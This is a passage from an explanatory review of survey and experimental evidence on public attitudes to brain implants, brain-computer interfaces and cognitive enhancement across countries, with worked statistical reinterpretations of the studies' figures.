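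A p-value measures how unlikely a gap at least this large would be if there were really no difference, so with 1,403 people even a small gap can have a low p-value. The p-value can be used to estimate the size of the effect roughly. A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.3. The partial correlation is t / √(t² + df), where df is the number of respondents minus the number of quantities estimated, here about 1,390. That gives 3.3 / √(10.9 + 1,390), or about 0.09. Squaring this shows that the gap between Spain and Canada accounts for about 0.8% of the variation in this kind of concern that the other traits leave unexplained. The gender gap in worries about the self (p = 0.004) is slightly smaller, at 0.6%. None of the other effects looks large either, since the chart of standardised coefficients runs only from −0.2 to 0.4.

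The Spanish result may help explain why Spaniards welcomed augmentation in one poll but mostly refused a brain chip in another. They seem to like the idea of a better brain while worrying about hacking and surgery, but the gap is far too small to explain the whole difference between the polls. The gap probably doesn't come from a Spanish habit of choosing high numbers, because that should also have raised their scores on worries about the self.

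Experience of disability was associated with less concern about the self but more concern about consequences. People with a disability but no paralysis worried less about the self than people with no disability, and so did those with a paralysed friend or relative. People with disabled friends or relatives, paralysed or not, worried more about consequences. Paralysed respondents did too, although they made up only 1% of the sample, or about 14 people. Sample and colleagues suggest that everyday difficulties are more pressing for these groups than philosophical questions about humanity.

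Respondents knew little about BCIs beforehand, rating their own knowledge at 3.5 out of 10, and all 26 items described possible problems, which encourages people to worry. The ranking of the items is therefore more trustworthy than how high the ratings were.

### Ethical judgement and the wish for an implant

Consumer researchers have asked students whether they themselves intend to use an insideable, a device implanted in the body. Murata, Arias-Oliva and Pelegrin-Borondo (2019), in *Cross-cultural study about cyborg market acceptance*, surveyed 300 students in Japan and 286 in Spain. They modelled how intention was statistically related to three factors: ethical awareness, perceptions of innovativeness and perceived risk. Ethical awareness had the strongest influence. The researchers had chosen the two countries for their different cultures, including different attitudes to modifying the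 body, but found no statistically significant difference in acceptance.

A sample of this size could have missed a small difference. If the answers varied about as much as those in a larger student survey, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the margin of error for the gap between the two countries would be 1.96 × 3.1 × √(1/300 + 1/286), or about 0.5 points. The result is good evidence against a large gap between Japanese and Spanish students, but not against a gap of a few tenths of a point. Students in the two countries could also be equally accepting for different reasons.

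The larger survey covers 1,563 students in seven countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Some of its Japanese and Spanish students may also be in the smaller survey, since the two projects share researchers. *The influence of ethical judgements on acceptance and non-acceptance of wearables* (de Andrés-Sánchez, Arias-Oliva and colleagues, 2021) reports how the students rated wearables and insideables on the multidimensional ethics scale, a tool from business ethics that splits moral judgement into five dimensions. The table gives the average score for each dimension and for intention to use, from 0 to 10, where higher is more favourable.

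| Dimension | What students judged | Wearables | Insideables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral equity | Whether use is just, fair and morally right | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Relativism | Whether family and friends, culture and tradition accept it | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Egoism | Whether it benefits and gratifies the user | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Utilitarianism | Whether benefits outweigh costs | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Contractualism | Whether it respects unspoken promises and duties | 6.2 | 4.7 |
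| Intention to use | Whether the student intends and expects to use it | 6.4 | 3.7 |

Students' ethical ratings of insideables (implants) were close to the midpoint of 5, but their intention to use one was well below it. At least a quarter gave the lowest possible answer on intention. Many students seem to think an implant is morally tolerable but not something they want.

#### What 48% of the variance means

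An earlier analysis of the same students' answers found that the five dimensions together explained 48% of the variance in intention to use insideables. Egoism had the most influence and contractualism the least.

A student's ethical judgements are a useful but rough guide to intention. Variance is the average squared distance between people's answers and the mean, and R² is the share of it that a model's predictions explain. The standard deviation here is 3.1, so the total variance is about 9.6. Explaining 48% of that leaves about 5.0, so a typical prediction misses by √5.0, or about 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

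Students answered the questions about ethics and about their intentions in the same questionnaire, and someone who already wants an implant may call it fair for that reason. The 48% figure therefore doesn't show that changing students' moral views would change their intentions. It also doesn't mean that 48% of students decide on ethical grounds. "Ethics" is a loose name for what the scale measures, because its most influential dimension is whether using the device would be gratifying and good for oneself, which is very close to whether one wants it. The figure also gives no information about differences between countries, because the analysis pools the students from all seven.

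#### Does ethics work as a veto?

De Andrés-Sánchez and colleagues reanalysed the data to test whether the judgements that lead people to refuse a device are the reverse of those that lead them to accept it. Their method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, gives each student a score from 0 to 1 for how fully they belong to a group, such as students who find insideables unfair (score x) or students who don't intend to use them (score y). The consistency of the link from x to y is Σ min(x, y) / Σ x. A value near 1 means that students who belong to the first group nearly always belong to the second at least as fully.

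An unfavourable judgement on any one of the five dimensions was by itself consistently associated with refusing an insideable, with consistencies between 0.90 and 0.94. Favourable judgements were less consistently associated with acceptance, at 0.71 to 0.74, below the usual threshold of 0.75 or 0.8. This suggests that moral objections stop people from wanting an implant, but that people who morally approve of implants don't necessarily want one.

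This is plausible, but the result may partly reflect how low intention was overall. It averaged only 3.7 out of 10, so most students were closer to refusing than accepting, and almost any trait will seem to lead to refusal when most people already lean that way. The results for wearables support this explanation. Most students leaned towards using wearables, and the pattern reversed. Combinations of favourable judgements predicted use with consistencies above 0.9, while combinations of unfavourable ones predicted refusal with consistencies of only 0.76 to 0.80.

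#### A check from Mexico

Yáñez Luna, González Ramírez and colleagues, in *Adopting Wearables and Insideables Technologies*, gave a related questionnaire to 152 young people, mostly undergraduates, in the Mexican city of San Luis Potosí. Their average intention to use insideables was 5.5, compared with 3.7 in the seven-country survey. The paper describes the scale as running from 0 for strong agreement to 10 for strong disagreement, so a higher score would mean a weaker intention. This description is almost certainly a mistake, because it would also mean that the students thought wearables were riskier than implants.

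The Mexican respondents were keener on implants by 1.8 points, but they were also keener on wearables (7.6 compared with 6.4), so only about half a point of the difference is specific to implants. The rest could reflect a general liking for gadgets or a habit of choosing high numbers. With 152 people from one city, even the half-point may be due to chance. Few polls on brain chips include such a comparison, and without one a high national score is hard to interpret.

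### Workshops in six countries and a survey in Japan

Questionnaires can only measure the worries that researchers thought to ask about. TechEthos, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies, ran 20 workshops where 331 participants in Austria, the Czech Republic, Romania, Serbia, Spain and Sweden could raise their own. The workshops covered neurotechnology, climate engineering and virtual reality. Participants played a game about the future effects of each technology and discussed what mattered to them.

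In *Anticipation of societal embedding of new and emerging technologies* (Buchinger, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023), participants said before the game whether each technology made them feel excited, concerned or both. For BCIs, 54% of the votes were for excitement and 46% for concern. Concern was lower for chatbots (34%) and brain imaging (17%). After the game, more than 70% of participants were excited or very excited about the technologies, but the questions had changed, so this doesn't show that discussion made people more excited.

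Inequality came up far more in the workshops than the ratings from Canada, Germany and Spain would suggest. Unfair enhancement was one of the least worrying items on Sample and colleagues' list, but one workshop participant feared that "Rich people will be able to become 'superhumans'" and gain ever more power over others. Discussion may have made the issue more vivid than a rating scale did, and the project had tried to recruit people from vulnerable groups. The workshop percentages combine all six countries, and Buchinger and colleagues do not treat the participants as representative.

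In the summer of 2022, researchers in Japan surveyed 2,000 adults from an online panel and 108 neuroscientists to compare their views on technologies that record, decode or alter brain activity. Among the public, 64% viewed the use of such technologies positively, 4% negatively, and 32% were neutral or undecided. Most expected medical (79%) and educational (61%) uses to become acceptable. They were warier of commercial use, with 30% expecting it to be unacceptable and 43% undecided.

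The two groups differed over what should decide whether society accepts the technology. A third of the public chose the seriousness of possible risks and accidents, compared with 19% of the neuroscientists, who most often chose scientific validity (52%). More than 80% of the public also thought it important for ethical guidelines to cover psychological continuity (whether someone remains the same person), so worries about the self are evidently not confined to Western countries.

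Question wording could account for much of the contrast between Japan and three other countries on police use. In Japan, 63% expected uses that benefit society, such as crime prevention and criminal investigation, to become acceptable, while Canadians, Germans and Spaniards were most worried about military, police and security use. The Japanese respondents were predicting what would become accepted, and their question presented crime prevention as a benefit. Respondents in the other survey reported how worried they were about a category that grouped the police with the army.

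### Whether viewpoints follow national lines

Most of these results are averages, which can hide people who disagree for opposite reasons. Q-methodology identifies the different viewpoints. Each participant sorts statements about a topic such as implants onto a grid from "most disagree" to "most agree", with fewer places at the ends than in the middle. Researchers then correlate participants instead of questions to find people who sorted the statements in similar ways.

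Because everyone fills the same grid, the correlation between two people is r = 1 − Σd² / 2S, where d is the difference between the positions they gave a statement and S is the sum of the squared positions on the grid. For example, a grid for nine statements with places at −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 has S = 12. Suppose two people place seven statements identically, but one puts "implants would give people freedom" at the top and "implants would give companies control" at the bottom, and the other does the reverse. Then Σd² = 4² + 4² = 32 and r = 1 − 32/24 = −0.33. The correlation is negative despite the seven identical placements because the two people disagree about what matters most to them. Factor analysis then groups people whose sorts are alike, and each group's typical sort is a viewpoint.

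The questionnaires suggest that each viewpoint group includes people from every country, and that countries differ mainly in their mix of viewpoints. In Sample and colleagues' data, gender and religiosity predicted both kinds of concern, while country predicted only one of them, and weakly. Q-methodology normally uses small groups chosen for variety, so it can show which viewpoints exist but not how many people hold them.

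These findings come from a narrow range of people. Students are younger and better educated than the public, and students in Tokyo and Madrid may be more alike than older people in those cities, which would make the countries look more similar than they are. The Japanese-Spanish, seven-country and Mexican surveys also share researchers and much of a questionnaire, so they aren't independent. The discussion-based research is mostly European too. SIENNA's *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to human enhancement technologies* draws on workshops in France, Germany, Poland, Greece and Spain. None of these academic studies covers Africa or South America, so they leave out Brazilians, South Africans and Moroccans, who are among the most enthusiastic people in the polls.

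## Surveys within single countries

Single-country surveys can go into more detail than a multi-country poll, and one covers China, which the SIENNA researchers had to leave out. Most Americans and Britons in these surveys would refuse an implant to improve a healthy mind, though most favour implants for paralysis. Chinese respondents seem more willing, with an average score of 54 out of 100, but the question they answered did not mention enhancement.

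### Brain chips in the United States

In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked American adults about computer chips implanted in the brain to help people process information more quickly and accurately. *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022, reports that 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea and 31% were unsure. When asked about themselves, 20% said they would want such a chip and 78% said they would not.

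More people would want a chip than think chips would be good for society. Pressure to keep up may be part of the reason, since 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread. Most respondents (62%) thought chips would make people more productive at work, but only 24% thought people would make better decisions. Another 31% expected worse decisions, and 42% expected no change.

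Support depended heavily on what the chip was for. Pew found that 77% favoured using it to restore movement to people with paralysis, and 64% favoured using it for mental decline in old age. Opinion was split on turning thoughts into text, with 32% in favour and 34% against. Searching the internet by thought, the closest use to cognitive merger that Pew asked about, was the least popular of the four, with 25% in favour and 42% against.

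Enhancement chips would be more acceptable to 59% of Americans if they could be switched off, and to 53% if they didn't require surgery. But people can find a chip more acceptable and still reject it, so these figures don't show that most Americans would accept one under those conditions. In the SIENNA poll, reversibility changed the minds of few Americans who opposed intelligence technology.

Among highly religious Americans, 81% said that brain chips meddle with nature and cross a line, compared with 50% of those with low religious commitment.

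Pew had asked a similar question in 2016, when about two-thirds of Americans did not want an implant that would give them a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information". The rise to 78% is hard to interpret because Pew had changed the wording, and the earlier version described a greater benefit. The share who expected implants to come into use before anyone fully understood their effects changed little, from 74% to 78%. American opinion may have hardened slightly over the five years, but the two surveys aren't enough to tell.

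### Support for banning AI-enhanced humans

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has asked US adults the survey questions that come closest to asking directly about merging with AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports that in late 2021, 63% of 1,232 respondents supported a ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and 65% supported a ban on "robot-human hybrids". According to the Sentience Institute, support for global bans on these technologies was 71% and 72%, respectively, in 2023, and 59% of respondents opposed uploading human minds to computers.

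Two random samples of this size could differ by about 4 points by chance, so the rise of 7 or 8 points is probably real. But it may have little to do with merging. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose even more over the same period, from 58% to 70%. The 2023 fieldwork began a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and Americans seem to have become warier of advanced AI in general.

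It is also unclear what respondents thought a ban would cover. For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) recruited people from online panels and matched them to the census. They defined a few terms, such as "sentience", but left the others undefined to keep the survey short and to see how people understood them. The undefined terms could apply to anyone from a person with an AI-powered hearing aid to a cyborg soldier.

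People's tendency to agree with statements probably inflated the figures too. In the 2023 survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when the researchers asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed it. Those shares total 108%, so at least 8 points must come from the wording of the question. If the tendency to agree raised both figures equally, true support was about 67%. A similar correction to the figures for the merger bans would still leave a large majority in favour.

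Support for a ban was much lower in a survey that described specific technologies. *Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,556 American adults a description of one implant or genetic treatment, with a stated benefit and risk. About 53% would adopt it, and only about 6% wanted to prohibit it. Most of those who would never use the technology still did not want to forbid it to others. Some of the descriptions involved restoring a lost ability, and none had an alarming label like "robot-human hybrids". The 71% in the Sentience Institute's survey is therefore better evidence of unease than of a settled wish for a ban.

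The data on the page for Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* end in 2023, before Neuralink's first human implant. No later results on these bans appear to be available.

### Willingness in one Chinese province

Xia and Yang (2024), in *Factors influencing the social acceptance of brain-computer interface technology*, analysed answers from 1,923 adults in the 2023 round of a Chinese survey of psychology and behaviour. Interviewers asked people face to face whether they would be willing to adopt the technology if it were legal and technically feasible. The average score was 54.4 on a scale up to 100.

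Xia and Yang call the sample national, but the sampling procedure they describe covers eight cities in a single province, Anhui. People in Beijing or Tibet might answer quite differently. The question also did not specify whether the device would need surgery, or whether it would treat an illness or enhance a healthy person.

Five traits predicted willingness. Multiplying each coefficient by the trait's standard deviation makes the effects easier to compare, because it gives the change in willingness that goes with a typical difference between people. For age, that is −0.182 × 17.57, or −3.2 points.

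| Trait | Change in willingness per standard deviation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Age | −3.2 |
| Socioeconomic status | +2.4 |
| Health | +1.8 |
| Learning ability (confidence, attitude to learning and perceived difficulty) | +1.6 |
| Support from family, friends and community | +1.6 |

Xia and Yang conclude that improving social support and learning ability is the key to raising acceptance. Their estimates give little reason to think so, because these two traits have the weakest links with willingness, and a survey taken at one time cannot show that changing them would make anyone more willing.

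All five traits together explain only 4.8% of the variation in willingness. Predictions from the model typically miss by 24.3 points, compared with 24.9 points for guessing the average for everybody. Men and women did not differ in willingness, although men are keener in nearly all the polls from other countries.

### Brain training and drugs in Japan

*A Cross-Sectional Study of Attitudes toward Willingness to Use Enhancement Technologies* (Nakazawa, Mori and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,258 members of a Japanese online panel in March 2021 about four scenarios. Two were about improving concentration before an important exam, and two were about gaining a more cheerful personality before a job interview. In each pair, one scenario used neurofeedback, in which people lie in an MRI scanner and learn to adjust their own brain activity, and the other used a drug normally prescribed for an illness.

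For either goal, about 30% wanted the scanner training and 23% to 24% wanted the drug. The paper's abstract gives an overall figure of about 20%, which is lower than any of the four results. People preferred the training even though it took eight hours and cost ¥40,000, four times as much as the drug. The drug's possible mild side effects may explain this preference just as well as a dislike of changing the brain with chemicals. None of the scenarios involved an implant or a link to a computer that would think alongside the user, so the results are only indirect evidence about merging with AI.

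Between 18% and 21% of respondents thought the government should ban the technology completely. About 80% said they could tolerate other people using it even if they wanted it themselves and couldn't have it.

Nakazawa and colleagues also asked what people would do if others made the opposite choice. About 80% would stick to their own decision, but people who wanted the technology had eight times the odds of switching as people who didn't. In the first scenario, 374 people wanted the training and 884 did not, and 268 of them would follow others. An odds ratio of 8 would fit those totals if about 48% of the willing and 10% of the unwilling switched. These percentages are rough because the published ratio adjusts for other traits and probably exaggerates the raw difference. Still, they suggest that social pressure in Japan would at first discourage more people than it encouraged, whereas most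 Americans in Pew's survey expected widespread use to push people towards implants. Both findings could be right, since the pressure may reverse once most people have the technology.

### Implants for paralysis but not for anxiety in Britain

*Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri et al., 2025) surveyed 806 British adults between December 2023 and March 2024. Most joined through Prolific, a website where people sign up for academic studies, and others through personal and professional networks. Two-thirds had a degree and two-thirds were atheists, both well above the national share, so the sample does not represent the public. Most (65%) had never heard of brain-computer interfaces.

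Respondents chose which kinds of BCI they would consider for various purposes, and could pick more than one. The paper gives percentages of all answers. The table uses the paper's counts to give percentages of the 806 respondents instead, so rows can add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose | Would consider an implant | Would consider a non-invasive device | Would consider neither |
|---|---|---|---|
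| Complete paralysis | 78 | 51 | 8 |
| Parkinson's disease | 65 | 59 | 7 |
| Dementia | 52 | 64 | 10 |
| Depression | 11 | 60 | 36 |
| Anxiety | 9 | 58 | 39 |
| Better memory or attention | 13 | 48 | 45 |
| Greater strength or speed | 11 | 38 | 57 |

Respondents were no keener on implants for depression and anxiety than for a better memory, so the usual contrast between treatment and enhancement does not fit these answers well. They may have thought that pills and therapy make surgery unnecessary, or they may dislike a device that changes moods. About half would consider a device to improve memory or attention if it did not require surgery, so many of those who refuse an implant are not against enhancing the mind.

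Half of respondents agreed that using invasive BCIs in healthy patients is morally wrong, and only 18% disagreed. The 13% who would consider an implant for better thinking is close to the 11% of Britons who told YouGov they would consider a brain chip, although the samples were very different.

El-Osta and colleagues prominently report that 98% were concerned about the risks of implantation, but this figure needs correcting because they asked only people who had already named the operation as an obstacle. In the whole sample, 595 people (74%) had named it. Cost put off 67%, hacking 36% and a possible change of personality 31%.

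### Cyborg technologies in Switzerland

A research group at the University of Zurich is one of the few to have asked the same questions in more than one survey. For *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*, Latzer, Festic and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,078 Swiss internet users aged 14 and over about "cyborg technologies", meaning non-medical products that people wear or have implanted, such as headbands that record brain activity and microchips under the skin.

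They report that 10% of internet users want to use these products once they are available and affordable, while 77% do not, but they asked only people who had heard of the products and did not already use them. That was about 260 people, judging by the counts for the same survey in *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies* (Frascaria, Festic and Latzer, 2026). The 10% therefore represents roughly 26 people, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and excludes the two-thirds of respondents who had never heard of the technology.

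It is hard to tell whether these technologies are spreading. Frascaria and colleagues find that the share of users rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2025 and that awareness rose from 25% to 33%. Latzer and colleagues report that 11% used wearable products in 2023 and 37% had heard of them, compared with 8% and 31% for wearables and implants together in 2025. Those figures would mean a fall. The two publications probably combined the 2023 answers on wearables and implants differently. Some self-described users also listed fitness watches and blood-sugar monitors, which the researchers had not meant to count.

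The Swiss results are more informative about why people differ. Frascaria and colleagues used a statistical method to group people with similar answers, and found that 43% were sceptical, 44% were considering the technology and 14% were convinced. The groups differed greatly in the benefits they expected but only slightly in the risks they saw. Enthusiasts seem to know about the dangers and think the technology is worth having anyway, so a convincing use may win over more sceptics than reassurance about safety would.

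Like the Americans, most Swiss respondents expected social pressure, with 65% saying pressure on everyone to use these technologies would increase. Most (63%) also thought people should be completely free to decide how far to use technology to improve themselves, and only 14% thought there was a moral duty to do so.

### Why the percentages do not belong in one ranking

Surveys of Americans alone have produced figures of 11%, 20%, 34% and 53%, depending on the question, so ranking these countries by willingness, with China first and Switzerland last, could be misleading. YouGov asked about a brain chip with no stated purpose and got 11%, while Pew asked about a chip for processing information and got 20%. *Adoption of Human Augmentation Technologies for Non-Medical Applications* (Frascaria, Jaramillo-Dent and Latzer, 2026) reviews the field and cites a 2018 survey in which 34% were interested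 in using augmentation technologies. The 53% comes from responses to descriptions that Immordino and colleagues wrote.

The highest and lowest American figures differ by 42 points, more than the 27 points between India and the United States in YouGov's poll. Changing opinion is unlikely to explain the American gap, because willingness would have had to fall by two-thirds between 2018 and 2024 and then rise almost fivefold by 2026.

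German figures vary just as much. The same review reports that 57% of Germans were open to using the technology, a figure from a 2018 survey of 1,000 adults about BCIs by Schmid, Kessner and colleagues (2021). In a survey for the industry association Bitkom, 35% said they would have a chip under the skin, for instance to measure blood sugar, according to heise online's *Bitkom survey*. Yet 77% of Germans refused the brain chip described in YouGov's survey.

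The single-country surveys differ in almost everything that affects an answer.

| Country | What people considered | Stated purpose | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2021) | A chip in the brain | Processing information better | Adults |
| China | Any BCI | None | Adults in eight cities in Anhui |
| Japan | Scanner training or a drug | Concentration or cheerfulness | Members of an online panel |
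| Britain | An implanted or non-invasive BCI | A list of illnesses and enhancements | Mostly members of a research website |
| Switzerland | Wearable or implanted products | Self-improvement in general | Internet users who knew of the products but did not use them |

The Chinese result is an average score of 54, not a percentage of people. That average could mean that nearly everyone was lukewarm, or that about half were eager and half were opposed. If the scores followed a bell curve with the published average and spread, about 57% of respondents would be above 50 and 20% above 75. Depending on which score counts as "willing", China could look more enthusiastic than any market in YouGov's poll or no more enthusiastic than Italy.

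Comparisons within a survey are much safer than comparisons between surveys, because the same people answered the questions in the same format. For example, Britons' preference for treating paralysis over improving memory does not depend on how anyone defines willingness.

### Where hardly anyone has asked

Most of the evidence comes from Europe, North America and a few Asian countries. Frascaria and colleagues reviewed 61 studies on non-medical augmentation and found that those on prospective users were concentrated in Europe, particularly Spain and Germany, and that only six of them had representative data. Several papers also reuse the same survey answers, so the number of publications makes the evidence look broader than it is. Six of them draw on the survey that asked students in Chile, China, Denmark, Japan, Mexico, Spain and the United States about insideables.

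Africa has the least coverage. *Our Cyborg Future*, from Robotics & Automation News, lists the 16 countries in Kaspersky's 2020 poll, and Morocco is the only African one. South Africa was the only African country in the SIENNA survey. Latin America has somewhat more coverage. The SIENNA survey included Brazil, YouGov's poll included city dwellers in Mexico, and researchers have surveyed students in Chile and Mexico. Research groups in Chile and Colombia have also published on the subject.

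The main results for the Muslim world come from Morocco, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, and a group in Malaysia has also published several studies. None of the multi-country polls on brain chips and augmentation included Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt, Pakistan or Bangladesh, which together have around 900 million people.

American results are a poor guide to opinion in these countries. The most religious Americans are the most opposed to brain chips, but Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, both devout countries, were among the most willing in YouGov's poll, and Morocco, also devout, ranked near the top on augmentation. Those samples may have missed many poorer and rural people, whose views could be very different.

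## Experiments on what changes people's answers

The purpose of a brain device can change people's answers more than any other detail researchers have varied. In a German experiment, describing a device as an enhancement rather than a treatment moved answers by about half the scale, more than most gaps between countries in the polls. A larger American experiment found a much smaller effect, probably because it defined the boundary between treatment and enhancement differently. No experiment has covered enough of the world to show whether the same details matter everywhere.

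### What random assignment adds to a poll

In a Pew survey, most Americans said an off switch would make a brain chip more acceptable, but people can be wrong about what would change their minds. Researchers could test the switch's effect with a vignette experiment in which only a random half of the sample reads about it.

The effect of the switch is the difference between the two halves' average answers. With n people split evenly and a standard deviation of s within each half, the standard error of that difference is 2s/√n. One of the German experiments had 1,089 people and a standard deviation of 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, so its standard error was 2 × 1.1 / 33, or about 0.07 points. An effect of more than twice that, or 0.14 points, is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

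An experiment also needs a representative sample less than a poll does. A panel full of technology enthusiasts would give too high an estimate of how many people want an implant in both halves of the sample, so most of the error cancels when the halves are compared. The comparison is still biased if the detail that differs between the halves matters more to enthusiasts than to everyone else.

Researchers can't assign nationality at random, so any gap between countries may reflect other differences between the samples, such as age, income or how a word was translated.

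### Treatment and enhancement in Germany

*Public attitudes towards neurotechnology* (Sattler and Pietralla, 2022) reports two experiments with German adults, one on brain stimulation devices (1,090 people) and one on BCIs (1,089). Respondents came from a panel that recruits its members offline from a random telephone sample, so people cannot sign up on their own. Each respondent read one description of a device. The device was either worn or implanted, and its purpose was either medical treatment or better performance at work or in leisure time. Half the respondents rated the device's moral acceptability before their own willingness to use it, and the other half did the reverse.

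The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages for treatment and enhancement are estimates based on the published overall averages and effects, assuming half the respondents read each version.

| Device and question | Treatment | Enhancement | Effect of implanting it | Effect of asking about morality first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation, acceptability | 3.1 | 0.9 | −0.21 | +0.08 (could be chance) |
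| Brain stimulation, willingness | 2.7 | 0.4 | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| BCI, acceptability | 3.1 | 1.2 | −0.35 | +0.17 |
| BCI, willingness | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.35 | +0.21 |

Purpose matters far more than anything else in the table. When half the sample reads each version, an effect of size b contributes (b/2)² to the variance. Purpose therefore contributes (2.09/2)² of the total variance of 1.55² in willingness to use a BCI, or about 45%. Implanting the device contributes about 1%.

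Schulz and colleagues report that this study found 28.7% of Germans willing to use brain stimulation devices. In the original paper, that figure is the share who found BCIs completely acceptable. Only 14.6% were certain they would use a brain stimulation device, and 20.3% were certain they would use a BCI. All these figures combine treatment and enhancement, so we can learn little from them about attitudes to either one.

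People who found a device acceptable were usually willing to use it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.83 for BCIs and 0.81 for brain stimulation. Part of the correlation arises because a device's purpose moved both answers in the same direction, but removing that effect still leaves correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.6. Religious respondents, however, found the devices less acceptable but were not significantly less willing to use them.

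Respondents who had felt more stressed over the past year rated both devices as more acceptable for enhancement and were more willing to use them for it. Some of the demand for enhancement may therefore come from people who are struggling to cope rather than from people who want to be superhuman.

### A smaller effect in the United States

Immordino and colleagues carried out their American experiment in October 2025, with an online sample matched to the census. They varied four features at random:

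- the benefit, which was younger-looking skin, resistance to respiratory infections, or better memory and concentration
- the method, which was an implant, gene editing that children would inherit, or gene editing that they would not
- the purpose, which was to restore normal levels or to go beyond them
- the severity of the side effects, which 1 in 100 users would suffer.

Adoption averaged 53%, ranging from 48% for younger-looking skin to 58% for resistance to infection. Calling the technology an enhancement lowered it by 5.5 percentage points, about as much as replacing mild side effects such as a rash with severe ones such as neurological damage (5.2 points).

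Purpose had a much smaller effect in the United States than in Germany, but participants in the two experiments answered different questions. The Germans considered using a device for medical reasons, so they could imagine being ill. The Americans said whether they would adopt the technology today. Some of them probably turned down an implant that restores normal memory because they were healthy and had little use for it, which would narrow the gap between treatment and enhancement. Germans may also care more than Americans about that distinction, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

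For memory and concentration, the benefit closest to cognitive merger, the enhancement label lowered willingness to adopt by about 8 points. The published estimates still imply that about 50% of Americans would adopt an implant that raised these abilities above normal levels with only mild side effects. In Pew's survey, 20% wanted a chip to process information better. Immordino and colleagues described a small device "on or within the body", not necessarily in the brain, and mentioned better career prospects and a low risk. Any of these details could have raised their estimate, but no one appears to have compared the two wordings directly.

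### Refusing at any benefit

Immordino and colleagues asked people who had turned down the infection or memory technology how large a benefit would change their minds. Depending on the scenario, they could choose up to 10 more years of healthy life or up to a doubling of their salary, or they could tick a box to refuse regardless of the benefit. About 28% of all respondents in these scenarios ticked the box.

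The enhancement label raised the share of people who refused regardless of the benefit by 8.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for severe side effects. Immordino and colleagues conclude that many of these people hold a principle that no benefit can outweigh. When respondents explained their answers in their own words, 26% of this group mentioned moral boundaries, human nature or religion, more than five times the share among adopters.

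Most of the group still stated no moral objection, and 18% mentioned safety. A pay rise is also of no use to someone who has retired, and about a quarter of the sample was 65 or older. This may help explain why more people refused a salary increase (33%) than more years of health (22%). Principle probably explains a substantial part of the 28%, but not all of it.

### Personal demand and preferred rules

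In the American experiment, the details that affected how much people wanted the technology for themselves differed from those that affected how strictly they wanted it regulated. Few respondents favoured a ban or no regulation. About 44% wanted the technology to be legal but tightly controlled, 32% wanted moderate regulation and 3% wanted none. Even among people who would refuse the technology however large the benefit, only about 13% wanted a ban.

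Better memory and concentration raised more ethical concern than the other benefits. Yet respondents wanted about one point less regulation, on a scale from 0 to 10, for this technology than for one that made skin look younger, and they were more willing to subsidise it. The concern seems to be mostly about access. Respondents were more likely to say that the technology would make it harder to move up in society, and that it would be unfair if only people who could afford it benefited. People who fear being left behind may prefer subsidies to restrictions.

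Severe side effects, enhancement and inherited changes all made people want more regulation. But inherited changes also slightly increased adoption compared with implants, so a government that looked only at demand would misjudge what people want.

### Surgery and the order of questions

Respondents in the German experiments showed only a modest dislike of implants. Implanting the device changed how morally acceptable they found brain stimulation only when the purpose was enhancement, so they seem to tolerate surgery when there is a medical reason for it.

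Surgery mattered more in an American study of treatments for severe symptoms. *Public perceptions of neurotechnologies used to target mood, memory, and motor symptoms* (Furrer, Merner and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,052 people about four treatments. 61% said they would probably or definitely use pills, compared with 41% for magnetic stimulation through the scalp, 29% for focused ultrasound, which destroys a small area of brain tissue without an incision, and 21% for deep brain stimulation, which requires implanted electrodes.

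The average gap between magnetic and deep brain stimulation was 0.6 points on a five-point scale, nearly twice the largest effect of implanting a device in the German experiment. This may be because each American rated all four treatments and could compare them directly, while each German saw a single device. Pills were also far more familiar than the other three treatments, so avoiding surgery doesn't fully explain their lead.

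Furrer and colleagues randomly assigned the symptoms. Averaged over the four treatments, willingness was 3.4 out of 5 for movement problems, 3.0 for memory and 2.6 for mood. This fits the British survey in which people would consider an implant for paralysis but not for anxiety.

Question order had smaller effects, and their direction varied. In Germany, Sattler and Pietralla found that thinking about morality first made people slightly more willing, although they had expected it to make people less willing, as an earlier study had found. In the American experiment, Immordino and colleagues had half the sample consider social and ethical consequences before deciding, and these people were less likely to adopt. The German question was about moral acceptability, while the American questions also covered inequality and possible harm. Polls that list dangers first may therefore show less willingness.

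### Brain data and heart data

An AI system joined to someone's brain would have to read brain signals, so attitudes to sharing brain data are relevant to merger even when no implant is involved. *The reluctant allure of neurotechnologies across cultures* reports four preregistered experiments (the plans were recorded before data collection) with 627 people in Britain, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read about devices that infer emotions from brain activity, heart rate or pupil size. The scenarios also differed in whether a public or private institution received the data and whether the purpose was personal or collective.

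In every country, people were less willing to share brain data than heart data. They often judged heart data to be at least as reliable, so they did not think brain data revealed more. People familiar with the technologies were more willing to share data in general, but familiarity did not explain the extra reluctance to share brain data.

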